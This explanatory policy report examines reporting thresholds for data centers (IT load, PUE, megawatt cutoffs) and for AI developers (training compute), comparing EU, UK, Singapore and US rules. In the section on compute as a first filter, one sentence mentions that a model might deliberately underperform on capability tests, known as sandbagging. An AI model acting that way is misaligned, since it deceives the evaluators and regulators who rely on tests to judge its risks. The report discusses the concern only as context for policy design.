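# Reporting Thresholds for Data Centers and AI Developers: IT Load and Training Compute

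## What a reporting threshold is and how computing is measured

A reporting threshold is a cutoff above which a company must give information to a public authority. In AI policy, these companies either develop AI models or run data centers, the buildings full of servers where the models are trained and run. Lawmakers usually set the cutoff for a data center as an amount of electrical power, such as 10 megawatts (MW), and the cutoff for a developer as an amount of arithmetic, such as 10^25 operations, or as a sum of money. The European Commission collects reports from data centers to learn how much energy and water they use, while other governments care more about cyberattacks or about what the most capable AI models can do.

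### Reporting duties, licences and bans

A reader can tell very little about how strict a rule is from its threshold alone. Suppose a company plans a data center with 12 MW of computing equipment in a country where the legal threshold is 10 MW. If exceeding the threshold triggers a reporting duty, the company builds what it planned and sends the authority a form. If it triggers a licence requirement, the company needs permission, which the authority can make conditional or withdraw. If the law bans data centers above the threshold, the company can't build at that size.

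The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) is a clear example of a pure reporting duty. Operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of installed computing equipment must file a return every year that covers the site's location, its owner and operator, and about two dozen measurements, from total electricity use to the temperature of the waste heat. Nobody approves or rejects the site based on the return. A wasteful data center that reports honestly has complied, because the rules contain no minimum performance obligations, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). The Commission may add such obligations, and is consulting on minimum standards until December 14, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). A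 minimum standard would be a more demanding kind of rule, because data centers would have to meet it as well as report.

(Reporting to an authority is also different from publishing. Officials keep each site's return confidential and release only national and EU-wide totals, although the Commission plans public labels for individual sites from 2027.)

About two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centers will need a licence under a bill passed in October 2026, with fines of up to S$1 million or 10 percent of a firm's turnover in Singapore, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026).

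Britain is using one size threshold to trigger both reporting and stricter duties. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) puts data centers above a certain size under a regulator, Ofcom. According to the UK government's *Data centres* factsheet, an operator has three months from its designation to give Ofcom its name, address and contacts, and faces financial penalties if it doesn't. The operator must also protect its systems against attack and failure. The best threshold for requiring reports may not be the best one for requiring this protection.

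A cutoff is needed mainly because the definitions are so broad. In the British bill, a data center can be part of a building, so an office's server room with its own cooling and locks would plausibly qualify without a minimum size. Read literally, the definition of an AI developer includes a student who trains a tiny model on a laptop. Requiring everyone to report would waste a great deal of time, including that of the officials who have to read and check the forms. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a cutoff on training as an "initial filter", a simple test that excludes most models and leaves a few for closer study. The paper cites a precedent from outside AI, the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users, to assess the risks they create. A cutoff has to use something easy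 to measure, since a company needs to know whether it is above it.

### Power, energy and IT load

Power is the rate at which equipment draws electricity at a given moment, measured in kilowatts or megawatts (1 MW is 1,000 kW). Energy is the total drawn over a period, measured in kilowatt-hours or megawatt-hours. A site that draws a steady 10 MW uses 10 megawatt-hours in an hour and 87,600 in a year. A second site that draws 20 MW but runs for only half the year uses the same energy. A threshold in megawatts could therefore cover only the second site, while a threshold in annual megawatt-hours would cover both or neither.

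A power threshold must also specify which equipment it counts. IT load is the power drawn by servers, storage and network equipment. Facility power is the power drawn by the whole site, including cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. The gap between the two varies a lot. Cooling takes about 7 percent of the electricity in an efficient data center of the kind the largest cloud companies build and over 30 percent in a less efficient corporate one, according to *Energy-Efficient Data Centres* (2026), a report by eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the bloc's border and police databases.

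Engineers express the gap as power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = energy used by the whole site ÷ energy used by its IT equipment

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that every unit of electricity reached the computers. The factsheet version of eu-LISA's *Energy-Efficient Data Centres* gives an EU average of 1.36. At that average, a data center with 10 MW of IT load needs

10 MW × 1.36 = 13.6 MW

for the site as a whole. Going the other way, a site that draws 10 MW in total has only about 7.4 MW of IT load. A law that said "10 megawatts" without saying which kind would leave every site between those two readings in doubt.

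The 13.6 figure is an average. PUE compares energy over a whole year, so the site may well draw more on a hot July afternoon. Individual sites also differ widely from the mean. On the Commission's planned rating scale, the best grade requires a PUE of 1.15 or less and the worst applies above 1.9. For a site with 10 MW of computers, those grades correspond to an average draw of 11.5 MW or less and more than 19 MW. Some of this variation is unrelated to how well a site is run. The trade association EUDCA notes that two data centers of identical design will have different PUEs in different climates. A cutoff on facility power would therefore include some buildings and exclude others because of the weather, a problem that a cutoff on IT load avoids.

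IT load has a difficulty of its own, though, because a data center's equipment, its wiring and its meter can all give different answers. Take a hall whose builders provided power and cooling for 10 MW of computers. So far the company has installed servers whose nominal demand adds up to 6 MW, and on an average day those servers draw 4 MW. (These numbers are invented, but half-empty halls are ordinary.) The three figures then go by different names:

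- The rated IT load is 10 MW. In the Commission's regulation, this is the most that the power and cooling systems can handle at the intended level of reliability. In the British bill, it is the maximum power available for the IT equipment.
- The installed IT power demand is 6 MW. The Commission uses this one for its own cutoff, and lets operators report the rated figure instead where they can't determine the installed one, provided they indicate which they used.
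- The measured load is 4 MW, and it will be something else tomorrow.

With a 5 MW cutoff, this hall is in scope on the first two figures and out of scope on the third. Even people working on the same law can fail to distinguish these figures clearly. The UK government's factsheet describes rated IT load as the power supply to installed equipment "during normal operation", which sounds more like 4 or 6 MW than 10, though only the bill's wording would be legally binding.

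### Operations, and operations per second

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that a computer stores with a movable decimal point. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training means running data through the model and repeatedly adjusting those parameters. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations the whole process takes.

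FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures how fast a machine works, whereas FLOP measures how much work it has done. In Heim and Koessler's example, Nvidia's A100, an AI chip, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so running it for a week (604,800 seconds) takes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. That assumes full theoretical speed throughout. Real training runs achieve only a share of that speed, known as utilization, and at 40 percent utilization the same work would take two and a half weeks. Heim and Koessler recommend writing "FLOP" for the quantity because the plural "FLOPs" can be mistaken for the speed.

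FLOP/s and FLOP are related in the same way as power and energy. Megawatts and FLOP/s are rates that describe what a facility could do, while megawatt-hours and FLOP are totals that describe what somebody did. Thresholds for data centers and developers are awkward to compare largely because the usual data center cutoff is a rate and the usual developer cutoff is a total. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used both kinds of computing cutoff, with one reporting duty for models trained with more than a set number of operations and another for computing clusters capable of more than a set number of operations per second.

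10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, or ten million billion billion. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one calculation every second without stopping, they would need about 40 million years to do that many. A single A100 at full speed would need about a thousand years, and 53,000 of them would need a week. Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the amount by ten, so 10^26 operations take ten times as much computing as 10^25 and, at a given price of computing, cost ten times as much.

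Some rules use the cost of training instead of the number of operations. A training compute budget is the amount of money or the number of operations that a developer plans to use to train a model. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and of 10^26 at about $70 million, in 2024. They assume a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, which they call rather optimistic, and they leave out salaries and all the computing that a company does before and after the main training run. Whoever writes a rule in terms of money has to decide whether to count these costs. The conversion between money and operations also changes over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years.

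Large training runs are expensive, so developers estimate the number of operations beforehand from the model's design and the amount of data. The estimate gives them a good idea of the total, so an authority can ask for notice of a run before it starts.

### Who might have to report

So far, "the company" has referred to several different parties. Training a single AI model can involve five. A pension fund owns a building and leases it to a firm that runs the power, cooling and security. That firm rents out two halls to a cloud company, which fills them with its own servers. A software business buys time on those servers in bulk and resells it as a training service, which a start-up uses to train its model. Each of the five knows something that the others may not.

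| Party | In this case | What it knows at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | Pension fund | The address, the floor area, the lease |
| Operator | Firm running power and cooling | The rated IT load and the metered electricity |
| Tenant who owns the servers | Cloud company | The number and type of chips, and how busy they are |
| Cloud customer | Reseller of training services | How much computing time it bought, and for whom |
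| Developer | Start-up | The planned training compute, and what the model is for |

The Commission requires the operator to report and to name the owner separately. This works well for electricity, since the operator has the meters, but less well for the machines. In a colocation data center, customers bring their own servers, and EUDCA, a trade association, complains that operators have to report some information they generally cannot access. EUDCA has an interest in lighter duties, but the regulation supports its complaint. For the first two reporting periods, the regulation let colocation operators who couldn't gather enough data on server and storage capacity submit partial figures and estimate how much of the floor those figures covered. Operators may also set up an anonymous scheme to collect figures from their customers.

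The developer knows how much compute it used to train a model. The owner of the servers can check the developer's figure because, as Heim and Koessler argue, a compute provider can verify how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. The pension fund could tell the authority almost nothing about IT load or training compute.

One company often fills several of the five roles. A large technology company may train its own model on its own chips in its own building, and then the authority has only one party to write to. But such a company may be regulated twice for the same operations. The British bill regulates data centers and cloud services separately, so a cloud provider that runs its own data centers could fall under both headings. For this reason, Microsoft has asked for an exclusion, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

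### Two ways for a cutoff to fail

A threshold can cover data centers or developers that don't matter for its purpose and miss others that do. Heim and Koessler call such thresholds overinclusive and underinclusive. For example, a government that wants to know where large AI models are trained might require reports from sites with at least 10 MW of IT load. A bank with 12 MW of servers for card payments would then have to report, but a site with 8 MW of AI chips all working on one model would not. Training compute thresholds have the same weakness. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model tends to carry more risk, but both relationships are loose. Some models that took enormous amounts of compute are probably harmless, and some small ones may be dangerous.

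Lowering the threshold catches more of the sites that should report, but also more that shouldn't, such as those run by banks. Raising it catches fewer of both. Only a better choice of what to measure can reduce both the number of sites missed and the number caught by mistake.

How to balance needless reports against missed ones depends on what the rules require of those above the threshold. Filling in a form takes a company a few days of someone's time, while getting a licence could be much more burdensome. Heim and Koessler conclude that, other things equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, which implies that a threshold for reporting alone can be fairly low. It shouldn't be too low if the authority plans to verify the reports, because it would have to spend money checking the needless ones too.

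It is also easier to correct the mistake of covering a company that should be exempt than the mistake of missing one that should be covered. A company covered by mistake will object, and the EU's AI Act lets developers formally argue that a model above its compute cutoff does not pose the risk the cutoff is meant to identify. A company that the rule misses has no reason to come forward. The European Commission can classify a model below the cutoff as risky on other grounds, but only if it knows the model exists.

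## Deciding what the threshold is for and what it should measure

Governments usually want information about computing for one of four purposes: compiling energy statistics, planning the electricity grid, keeping essential services running, or watching for dangerous abilities in AI models. The right quantity to measure depends on the purpose, so a government that copies another country's threshold without sharing its purpose may collect reports from the wrong companies.

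### What each purpose needs

For energy statistics, the natural quantity to measure is the energy each site uses in a year. Rated IT load is a poor substitute because sites fill up at very different speeds. The half-empty hall described earlier, rated at 10 MW and drawing 4, would appear in the statistics at two and a half times its real consumption. Company-wide totals are worse because they can include much more than data centers. In *Information Is Power*, which argues for mandatory reporting, Maksimov says that most of the largest American cloud companies publish a single electricity figure for the whole organization, so Amazon's could include its grocery stores and warehouses. Maksimov also cites a 2024 review of 13 large operators, which found that only Google disclosed how much electricity its AI hardware used, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers separately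 from everything else. PUE is a poor substitute too, since a site with excellent cooling can have a good PUE even if its servers waste most of their power.

A reporting rule can use one quantity to decide who reports and ask them to report another. The European Commission selects sites by their installed power in kilowatts, then asks for their energy use in kilowatt-hours. This is sensible, because an operator can look up its installed equipment at any time but can't know a site's annual energy use until the year is over. In March 2026 the US Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, launched a voluntary pilot survey of 196 operators in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, D.C. It says a mandatory national survey will follow. That survey will probably need a cutoff, and the agency will then face the same choice of what to measure.

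Grid planners are concerned instead with the most power a site might draw through its connection. Cooling adds to that draw, so facility power is the right measure and IT load understates the draw. Annual energy use doesn't show the peak. But Maksimov argues that peak demand alone isn't enough, because two sites with the same peak can have very different patterns of demand. During training, demand can jump or drop in under a second as the chips alternate between calculating and saving their progress. Answering users' questions produces a steadier load that rises and falls with the time of day.

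Sudden drops in demand can be as troublesome as peaks. In Virginia, a voltage disturbance led 60 data centers to switch from the grid to their own generators, and grid operators had to cut power plant output quickly to prevent wider outages. Maksimov puts the drops seen on the eastern US and Texas grids at about 1,500 MW. Split evenly among 60 sites, that would be 25 MW each, so a cutoff set to capture only enormous data centers could miss most of the sites involved in such an event. On May 4, 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid, issued its highest level of alert over computing loads, and the first action it urged was to collect detailed information about them. However, NERC's standards don't bind the data centers themselves. A reporting law could fill that gap by using megawatts to decide who reports, with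 a form that covers protection settings and how the load behaves from second to second.

A threshold meant to keep essential services running should reflect who would be harmed if a data center failed, and power is a bad guide to that. Suppose a 2 MW data center holds the patient records for a region's hospitals, while a 200 MW one trains a single AI model. If the smaller one fails, surgeons may have to postpone operations that morning, whereas if the larger one fails, a company would lose a few days of work. Better measures would be the number of people who depend on the site and how quickly they could switch to another. Some laws outside computing come closer to this, such as the American rules that treat banks with at least $250 billion in assets as systemically important.

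It is hard to find anyone who can measure what a data center is used for. The operator of a colocation building may not know what its tenants' servers do, and the tenants' own customers change. Britain's use of rated IT load in a law about resilience is therefore understandable, since the operator can supply that number. But a threshold based only on size will miss a small data center that holds hospital records, so the regulator also needs a way to bring individual sites under the law.

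The most direct measure of dangerous AI capabilities is what a model can do when tested, such as whether it can help plan a cyberattack. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that regulating by capability would be more direct, but notes that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released it. Training compute is a less direct measure but is available sooner. Electricity use is a much weaker indicator, because a large data center may be streaming films and a developer can spread one training run over several sites. IT load does limit how much training a site could do, so it is useful for finding sites where a large run is possible.

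### Six tests of a metric

One test of a metric is how closely it tracks what concerns the government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) adds three practical tests: when the figure becomes available, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler use similar tests and add two more: cost and how easily a company can manipulate the figure.

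Timing matters because a developer that learns only after release that it is covered can no longer fulfill some duties, such as taking care over its training data. Measurability depends on an agreed method as well as an instrument. Heim and Koessler consider training compute easy to calculate, although no standard method exists, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cautions that companies don't necessarily track the exact amount they use. This could matter when the amount is close to a cutoff.

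Without outside checks, companies may decide that a law doesn't apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that hardly any companies complied with because it let them judge for themselves whether they were covered.

Cost covers both how expensive the figure is to produce and who pays for it. Heim and Koessler like training compute as a measure partly because a developer that uses a lot of it has, almost by definition, a large budget.

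A measure is open to manipulation if a company can lower the number without changing what the government cares about. A developer that halves its training compute while using the same methods gets a weaker model, but it may be able to lower its score on a test of hacking skills just by choosing a harder test.

The table's entries for training compute and tested capabilities mostly follow Heim and Koessler. The others are judgments based on how each quantity is defined and recorded.

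| Metric | Concern it follows | Ease of measurement | Known before the event? | Can outsiders check it? | Cost of the figure | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT load (rated) | Size of a computing site | Good, if the law says which load it means | Yes, from the design | Yes, by inspection | Low | Fair: owners can split a site |
| Facility power | Strain on the grid | Good | Yes, from the connection request | Yes, by the utility | Low | Fair: on-site generators can hide some of it |
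| Annual energy | Electricity use | Very good, by meter | No, only after a year | Yes, from utility records | Low | Good: mostly falls only with real use |
| Number of chips | Capacity to train and run AI | Fair: chips differ in speed | Yes, from orders | Partly, from sales records | Low to moderate | Poor: fewer, faster chips lower the count |
| Training compute | General AI capability, loosely | Good, but without a standard method | Yes, from the training plan | Partly, by the compute provider | Low | Good, for a given training method |
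| Training cost | The developer's resources | Poor: depends on prices and on which costs count | Yes, from the budget | Partly, from invoices | Moderate | Poor: discounts and internal prices change it |
| Tested capabilities | Dangerous abilities, most directly | Poor: experts disagree on the tests | No | Only with access to the model | High | Poor: developers can choose the tests |

Adding up chips' speeds is a simple fix for the weakness of counting chips. The revoked US order did this for computing clusters, and its reporting duty applied to machines within a single data center, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*.

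Dangerous capabilities have no such easy fix, because the figures an authority can get early and cheaply are only loosely related to the danger. The one figure that is closely related is expensive to obtain and available only late. Most of the argument about training compute is about how a government should deal with this problem.

### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's case for training compute accepts that its links to capability and risk are loose, and adds a step between compute and capability. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which is a measure of its errors in predicting data, and a lower loss tends to go with greater capabilities. In the simplest statistical model of such a chain, the correlations multiply, so if each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), the correlation between compute and risk would be

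0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but they recommend it because a regulator can get the figure early and check it with the compute provider.

Their rule for matching metrics to duties makes this defensible. The cruder the metric, the less burdensome and easier to reverse its consequences should be. A developer above the cutoff would notify the authority, test its model and assess the risks. Those results, not the compute figure, would determine which safeguards the law requires. The authority could ask for a few precautions in the meantime, such as protecting the model against theft during training, but the developer could drop them if the model turned out to be harmless. The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks in a similar way. It first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and studies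 the site in detail only if it does.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, reaches the same conclusion, but Heim co-wrote it, so it is hardly independent support.

Cost and timing are two reasons not to start with capability tests. Heim and Koessler stress a third, which is that it is very hard to prove that a model *lacks* an ability. Small changes in the wording of a question can produce very different answers, and a model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. They also consider "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in training methods. They advise regulators against using it for now because there is no agreed measure of performance on which to base the adjustment, and because the figures could reveal a company's technical progress to its rivals.

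They would also leave compute thresholds out of most AI law. An algorithm that screens job applicants can discriminate even if it took little compute to develop, so rules against discrimination should depend on how people use the system. Copyright rules should apply to large and small models alike.

### The case against compute, and the reply

The best-known critique is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), which concluded that compute thresholds as implemented were "likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers published the same month, relies heavily on her essay. The two are best read as a single argument from a company with a commercial interest in how governments regulate models.

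Hooker first argues that small models increasingly outperform large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B also easily outperformed BLOOM 176B, despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters. Hooker attributes this to cleaner data and better techniques, such as further training on examples of people's instructions. She also found that, over time, a growing number of large models on a public leaderboard scored below the best small one.

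These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. They compare numbers of parameters, but training compute also depends on the amount of data. If the smaller model was trained on far more data, the gap in compute may be much smaller than the gap in size. The models that performed better were also newer, which shows that the compute needed for a given ability falls over time. That is a problem for a fixed cutoff, but it doesn't show that compute makes little difference among models built at the same time.

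Cohere's primer is more persuasive on the second point, the link between capability and risk. A model that searches a historical archive can do little harm, while a similar model that summarizes hospital patients' notes might do a lot. Risk also depends on training data and safety work. Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, regardless of whether the current flows through a refrigerator, a lightbulb or a dangling live wire.

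Hooker also complains that no law explains why its cutoff is 10^25 or 10^26. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so she doubts that anyone could justify a particular number. Companies can also manipulate a badly defined measure. For example, the revoked US order set a lower cutoff for models trained mainly on biological data, and Cohere suggests that a developer could avoid it by keeping the share of such data just low enough. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, already occur in models far below any of the cutoffs. Hooker would prefer a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a top percentile of each year's models, and an index that combines several measures.

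Heim and Koessler accept much of this and even cite Hooker when they call compute a crude proxy. But they reply that she misunderstands what the threshold is for. If crossing it only leads to a report and some tests, a false alarm does little harm. It also doesn't matter whether every large model beats every small one, as long as the most dangerous models are usually above the threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a current model, argues that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but the most advanced models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

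Cohere's comparison with electricity arguably supports the reply. Wattage doesn't show whether something is a refrigerator or a live wire, yet a grid operator is right to ask questions about any new customer that wants 300 MW. Hooker's alternative, a percentile based on performance, also has a weakness, because the percentile is unknown until the developer has trained the model. But the reply doesn't answer two of her objections. It doesn't explain why a cutoff should be 10^25 rather than 10^24, and it offers no way to find a small model that is dangerous.

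Both sides were writing in 2024, and later evidence has supported each of them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) separates performance straight after pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from performance after further training. The earlier debate often mixed up the two. Straight after pre-training, models with more compute often did worse than models with less, as Hooker would expect. But after further training, the best performance reached with a given amount of compute rose consistently as compute increased. A regulator should care more about this second result, because the worry is what somebody could eventually get out of a model, so on balance the evidence favors using compute as a filter.

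In the same work, however, three underlying factors explained about 95 percent of the variation in the models' scores, and only one of them clearly increased with compute. Compute may therefore be a fair guide to general ability but a worse guide to particular skills. If the danger lies in a particular skill, such as designing a pathogen, compute could be a weaker filter than the rising ceiling suggests.

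Heim and Koessler's advice that regulators count only pre-training compute now looks out of date. They gave it partly because the later stages of training used little compute, usually about 1 percent of the pre-training amount and at most about 14 percent in the language models they knew of. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that went wrong, because reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn from rewards, has become more important. The compute that a model uses while answering has also become more important, and a training threshold does not count it.

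As methods improve, a fixed compute cutoff also corresponds to a higher level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls severalfold a year, with wide uncertainty. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that any fixed cutoff will cover more and more models.

Despite these problems, researchers still see compute as a useful filter. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) focuses on the computing that training thresholds miss but still considers the thresholds a useful first screen. Brundage and colleagues would rather define advanced AI by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best, but concede that measures of inputs are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Hooker was right that the relationship would shift quickly, but the case for using compute to decide who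 must report still holds, provided that the law counts more than pre-training and doesn't rely on compute alone.

### Scoping and combining thresholds

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* reaches nearly the same position by starting from a threshold's purpose. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated models above a compute cutoff. Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four kinds, by whether they measure the developer, the cost of the model, the model's properties or its impact on the public. By default, they recommend choosing the kind that matches the law's aim. A law meant to spare start-ups might base its threshold on the number of employees, one meant to prevent a particular misuse on test results for the relevant ability, and one addressing disruption to society on the number of users.

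They consider measures of company size generally undesirable, because a small firm can build a very influential model. In their view, compute shouldn't be used alone, and works best, if at all, as an initial filter that is easy to apply. Test results and observed impact look promising for safety policy, but nobody has settled which tests to trust, and the developer of a model that anyone can download may not know how many people use it.

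Public responses to their draft show that the argument over compute thresholds had narrowed by 2025. Of more than 60 submissions, some called the thresholds necessary and others wanted the draft to reject them more firmly, but all that addressed the question acknowledged significant flaws. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to allow for replacing the metric as well as updating the number.

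They give no formula for combining metrics. Their main example is the EU's AI Act, whose default cutoff is 10^25 operations. The Commission can also classify a model on other grounds, including test results, energy consumption and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models that don't meet the numerical criteria.

A law's coverage depends on how it combines its metrics as well as which ones it uses. Each additional metric can bring in more models if the law joins them with "or", as the EU in effect does, but can exclude models if it joins them with "and". The final text of SB 1047 used "and". As Pistillo and colleagues explain, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computing also cost over $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million.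 At that price, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to be covered, and more each year as computing became cheaper.

When a reporting threshold combines several measures, meeting any one of them should usually be enough to trigger the duty, because missing a model is a worse mistake than covering one unnecessarily. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with user counts to catch the most widely used. The tests can come second, so that at first only developers above the compute cutoff have to pay for them.

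### From purpose to number

Heim and Koessler advise policymakers to start with the risk, then identify the models that could pose it, then choose a metric, a threshold and the requirements. A reporting law should also settle who will report before it sets the threshold, because a cutoff is useless if the company that has to apply it doesn't have the figure it's based on.

Take a government that keeps learning about powerful new models from the news. It could proceed in this order:

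1. **Purpose.** Officials write down what they will do with the reports. Here, they want to hear about large training runs early enough to ask for tests before release.
2. **Metric.** Early notice rules out test results and annual energy as the cutoff. Planned training compute is available in time, and the test results can go on a later form.
3. **Reporting party.** The developer knows the planned compute, and the company that rents out the servers can check it afterwards. If the government has legal power only over the operators of buildings, it has to return to the second step. It might settle for IT load, which would show where large runs could take place but not whether one was planned.
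4. **Number.** Officials estimate how many companies would be above each possible cutoff, how many reports their own staff could read, and what they would miss by setting it higher.

If the same government also wants to protect its grid, it should repeat all the steps for that purpose. It would probably choose to measure facility power, reported by each site's operator. It would then have one cutoff in operations and another in megawatts, and it wouldn't need to convert between them because they serve different purposes and apply to different companies.

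## Choosing a megawatt cutoff for data centers

Drafters can look to many megawatt cutoffs, from the EU's 0.5 MW to the 75 MW in a Texas law on grid connections. Most aren't comparable because they measure different things and trigger different duties, and several aren't law yet.

Lee reports that Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill, which passed on October 7, 2026, contains two cutoffs. A US Senate bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, would require large data centers to disclose their electricity and water use. Senator Mark Warner introduced it in July 2026. NERC, the grid reliability body, published a draft cutoff in April 2026, which the law firm Steptoe has analyzed.

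| Text | Cutoff | Quantity measured | Duty triggered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation 2024/1364 | 500 kW | Installed IT power demand | Annual return on energy, water and heat | In force |
| UK bill, sites that serve other organizations | 1 MW | Rated IT load | Notify Ofcom, manage security risks, report incidents | Bill, at a late stage in the House of Lords |
| UK bill, sites that serve only their owner | 10 MW | Rated IT load | The same | The same |
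| Singapore, data centre licence | 3 MW | Power for computing equipment | Licence with a PUE requirement | Passed October 2026, detailed rules to follow |
| Singapore, foundational digital infrastructure licence | 10 MW | Power for computing equipment | Licence with security, recovery and incident-reporting duties | The same |
| Warner bill | 25 MW | "Power demand", undefined | Disclosure before opening, then annual reports | Introduced in the Senate |
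| NERC draft | 20 MW at one connection of at least 60 kilovolts, including 1 MW of IT load | Connected load of the whole site | Registration, with reliability standards to follow | Draft of April 2026 |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | Demand at a single site | Disclosures and technical standards when connecting to the grid | In force since June 2025 |

### IT load or the whole site

The EU, Britain and Singapore measure IT load, while the American grid bodies measure the load of the whole site. At the average European PUE, whole-site load is about a third higher than IT load, so a law that applies the Texas number to IT load in effect sets a higher threshold.

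Warner's bill doesn't make the choice. It covers any data center "the power demand of which is 25 megawatts or more" and leaves power demand undefined. Suppose a site has 20 MW of IT load and a PUE of 1.36. The whole site then needs

20 MW × 1.36 = 27.2 MW

so the bill applies if power demand means the whole site, and doesn't if it means the computers. At that PUE, every site with between 18.4 and 25 MW of IT load is in the same position.

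The cutoff more likely applies to the whole site than to its IT load alone. Operators would have to report their peak electricity demand in megawatts each year, and in the electricity industry "demand" usually means the power a customer draws through its connection. But the same clause also covers the electricity a site "contracted for or consumed", and those amounts can differ widely. An operator might have a contract for 30 MW, a peak of 16 MW and an average of 12 MW, with only the contract above the cutoff. The bill doesn't specify how to measure the megawatts, which is odd because it defines PUE by reference to a numbered international standard.

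It could also be expensive, since an operator would face a penalty of up to $50,000 a day for negligently failing to file and up to $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to. The energy secretary and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency could settle the meaning in regulations, which the bill requires within 180 days of enactment. But existing data centers have to file their first disclosure within the same 180 days, so some operators might have to decide whether the law covers them before anyone has defined the term.

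### Rated, installed or measured load

The EU's cutoff applies to installed IT power demand, which changes whenever a customer installs a rack. For the annual return, the European Commission tells operators to use a weighted average if the figure changed during the year. A site with 300 kW of equipment until the end of June and 600 kW from July would average 450 kW but end the year above the 500 kW cutoff. The article that sets the cutoff doesn't specify whether the average or the year-end figure determines if the site has to report.

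Rated IT load mostly avoids this problem, because it changes only when somebody builds or upgrades something. A regulator can check it against the electrical drawings, and the operator doesn't need to ask its tenants what they have installed. The drawback is that unused capacity counts too. Under the British bill, a site with room for 10 MW of customers' servers and a single 500 kW tenant would have the same duties as a full one. That seems tolerable in a law about resilience, since the site may fill up within a year or two.

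Backup equipment complicates the definition of rated IT load. Many data centers have two complete power supplies, either of which can carry the whole load if the other fails. If each can deliver 5 MW, the rated load under the EU's definition is 5 MW, because the definition counts only the load a site can handle "while providing the desired service availability", and using both supplies at full capacity would leave no backup. Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*, a law firm's summary, gives the British definition as the maximum power available, with no such condition. On that wording alone, somebody could argue for 10 MW, which is exactly the British cutoff for a company's own data center.

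Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* follows the looser reading in the government's factsheet, which is based on normal operation. The two law firms also disagree about a site of exactly 1 MW. Foot Anstey puts it in scope, as does the factsheet, while Gowling WLG writes "more than 1MW", which leaves it out. The difference could matter because builders like round numbers too and may well build a 1 MW hall.

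Singapore may face the same question. In Lee's account, the lower cutoff applies to the power a site "uses" for its computing equipment and the higher one to the power its equipment requires. A half-full data center could be measured differently under those two wordings, which will have to be resolved in the legal definition.

None of the cutoffs on IT load clearly relies on a meter reading. Measured load shows most accurately what a site is doing, but it rises and falls with the weather and the customers' workload, so a site near the cutoff could move in and out of scope from month to month. A law that uses measured load should at least specify the highest reading over a fixed period, such as a year.

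### One building or a campus

Large data centers are often built in clusters. A planned campus in Blyth, in the north of England, could house up to ten, according to a November 2026 briefing from the House of Commons Library. Whoever sets a megawatt cutoff has to specify whether it applies to each building or to the whole group.

The preamble to the EU regulation could support either answer. It treats a data center as one unit whether it consists of "one structure or a group of structures", but it also defines a campus as a facility that houses more than one data center and requires a separate return for each. If an operator has four buildings in a business park with 400 kW of equipment in each, they form a single 1.6 MW data center when treated as a group of structures, which is more than three times the cutoff. If they are a campus, each building is a separate 400 kW data center and none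 has to report. The preamble doesn't explain how to tell a group from a campus.

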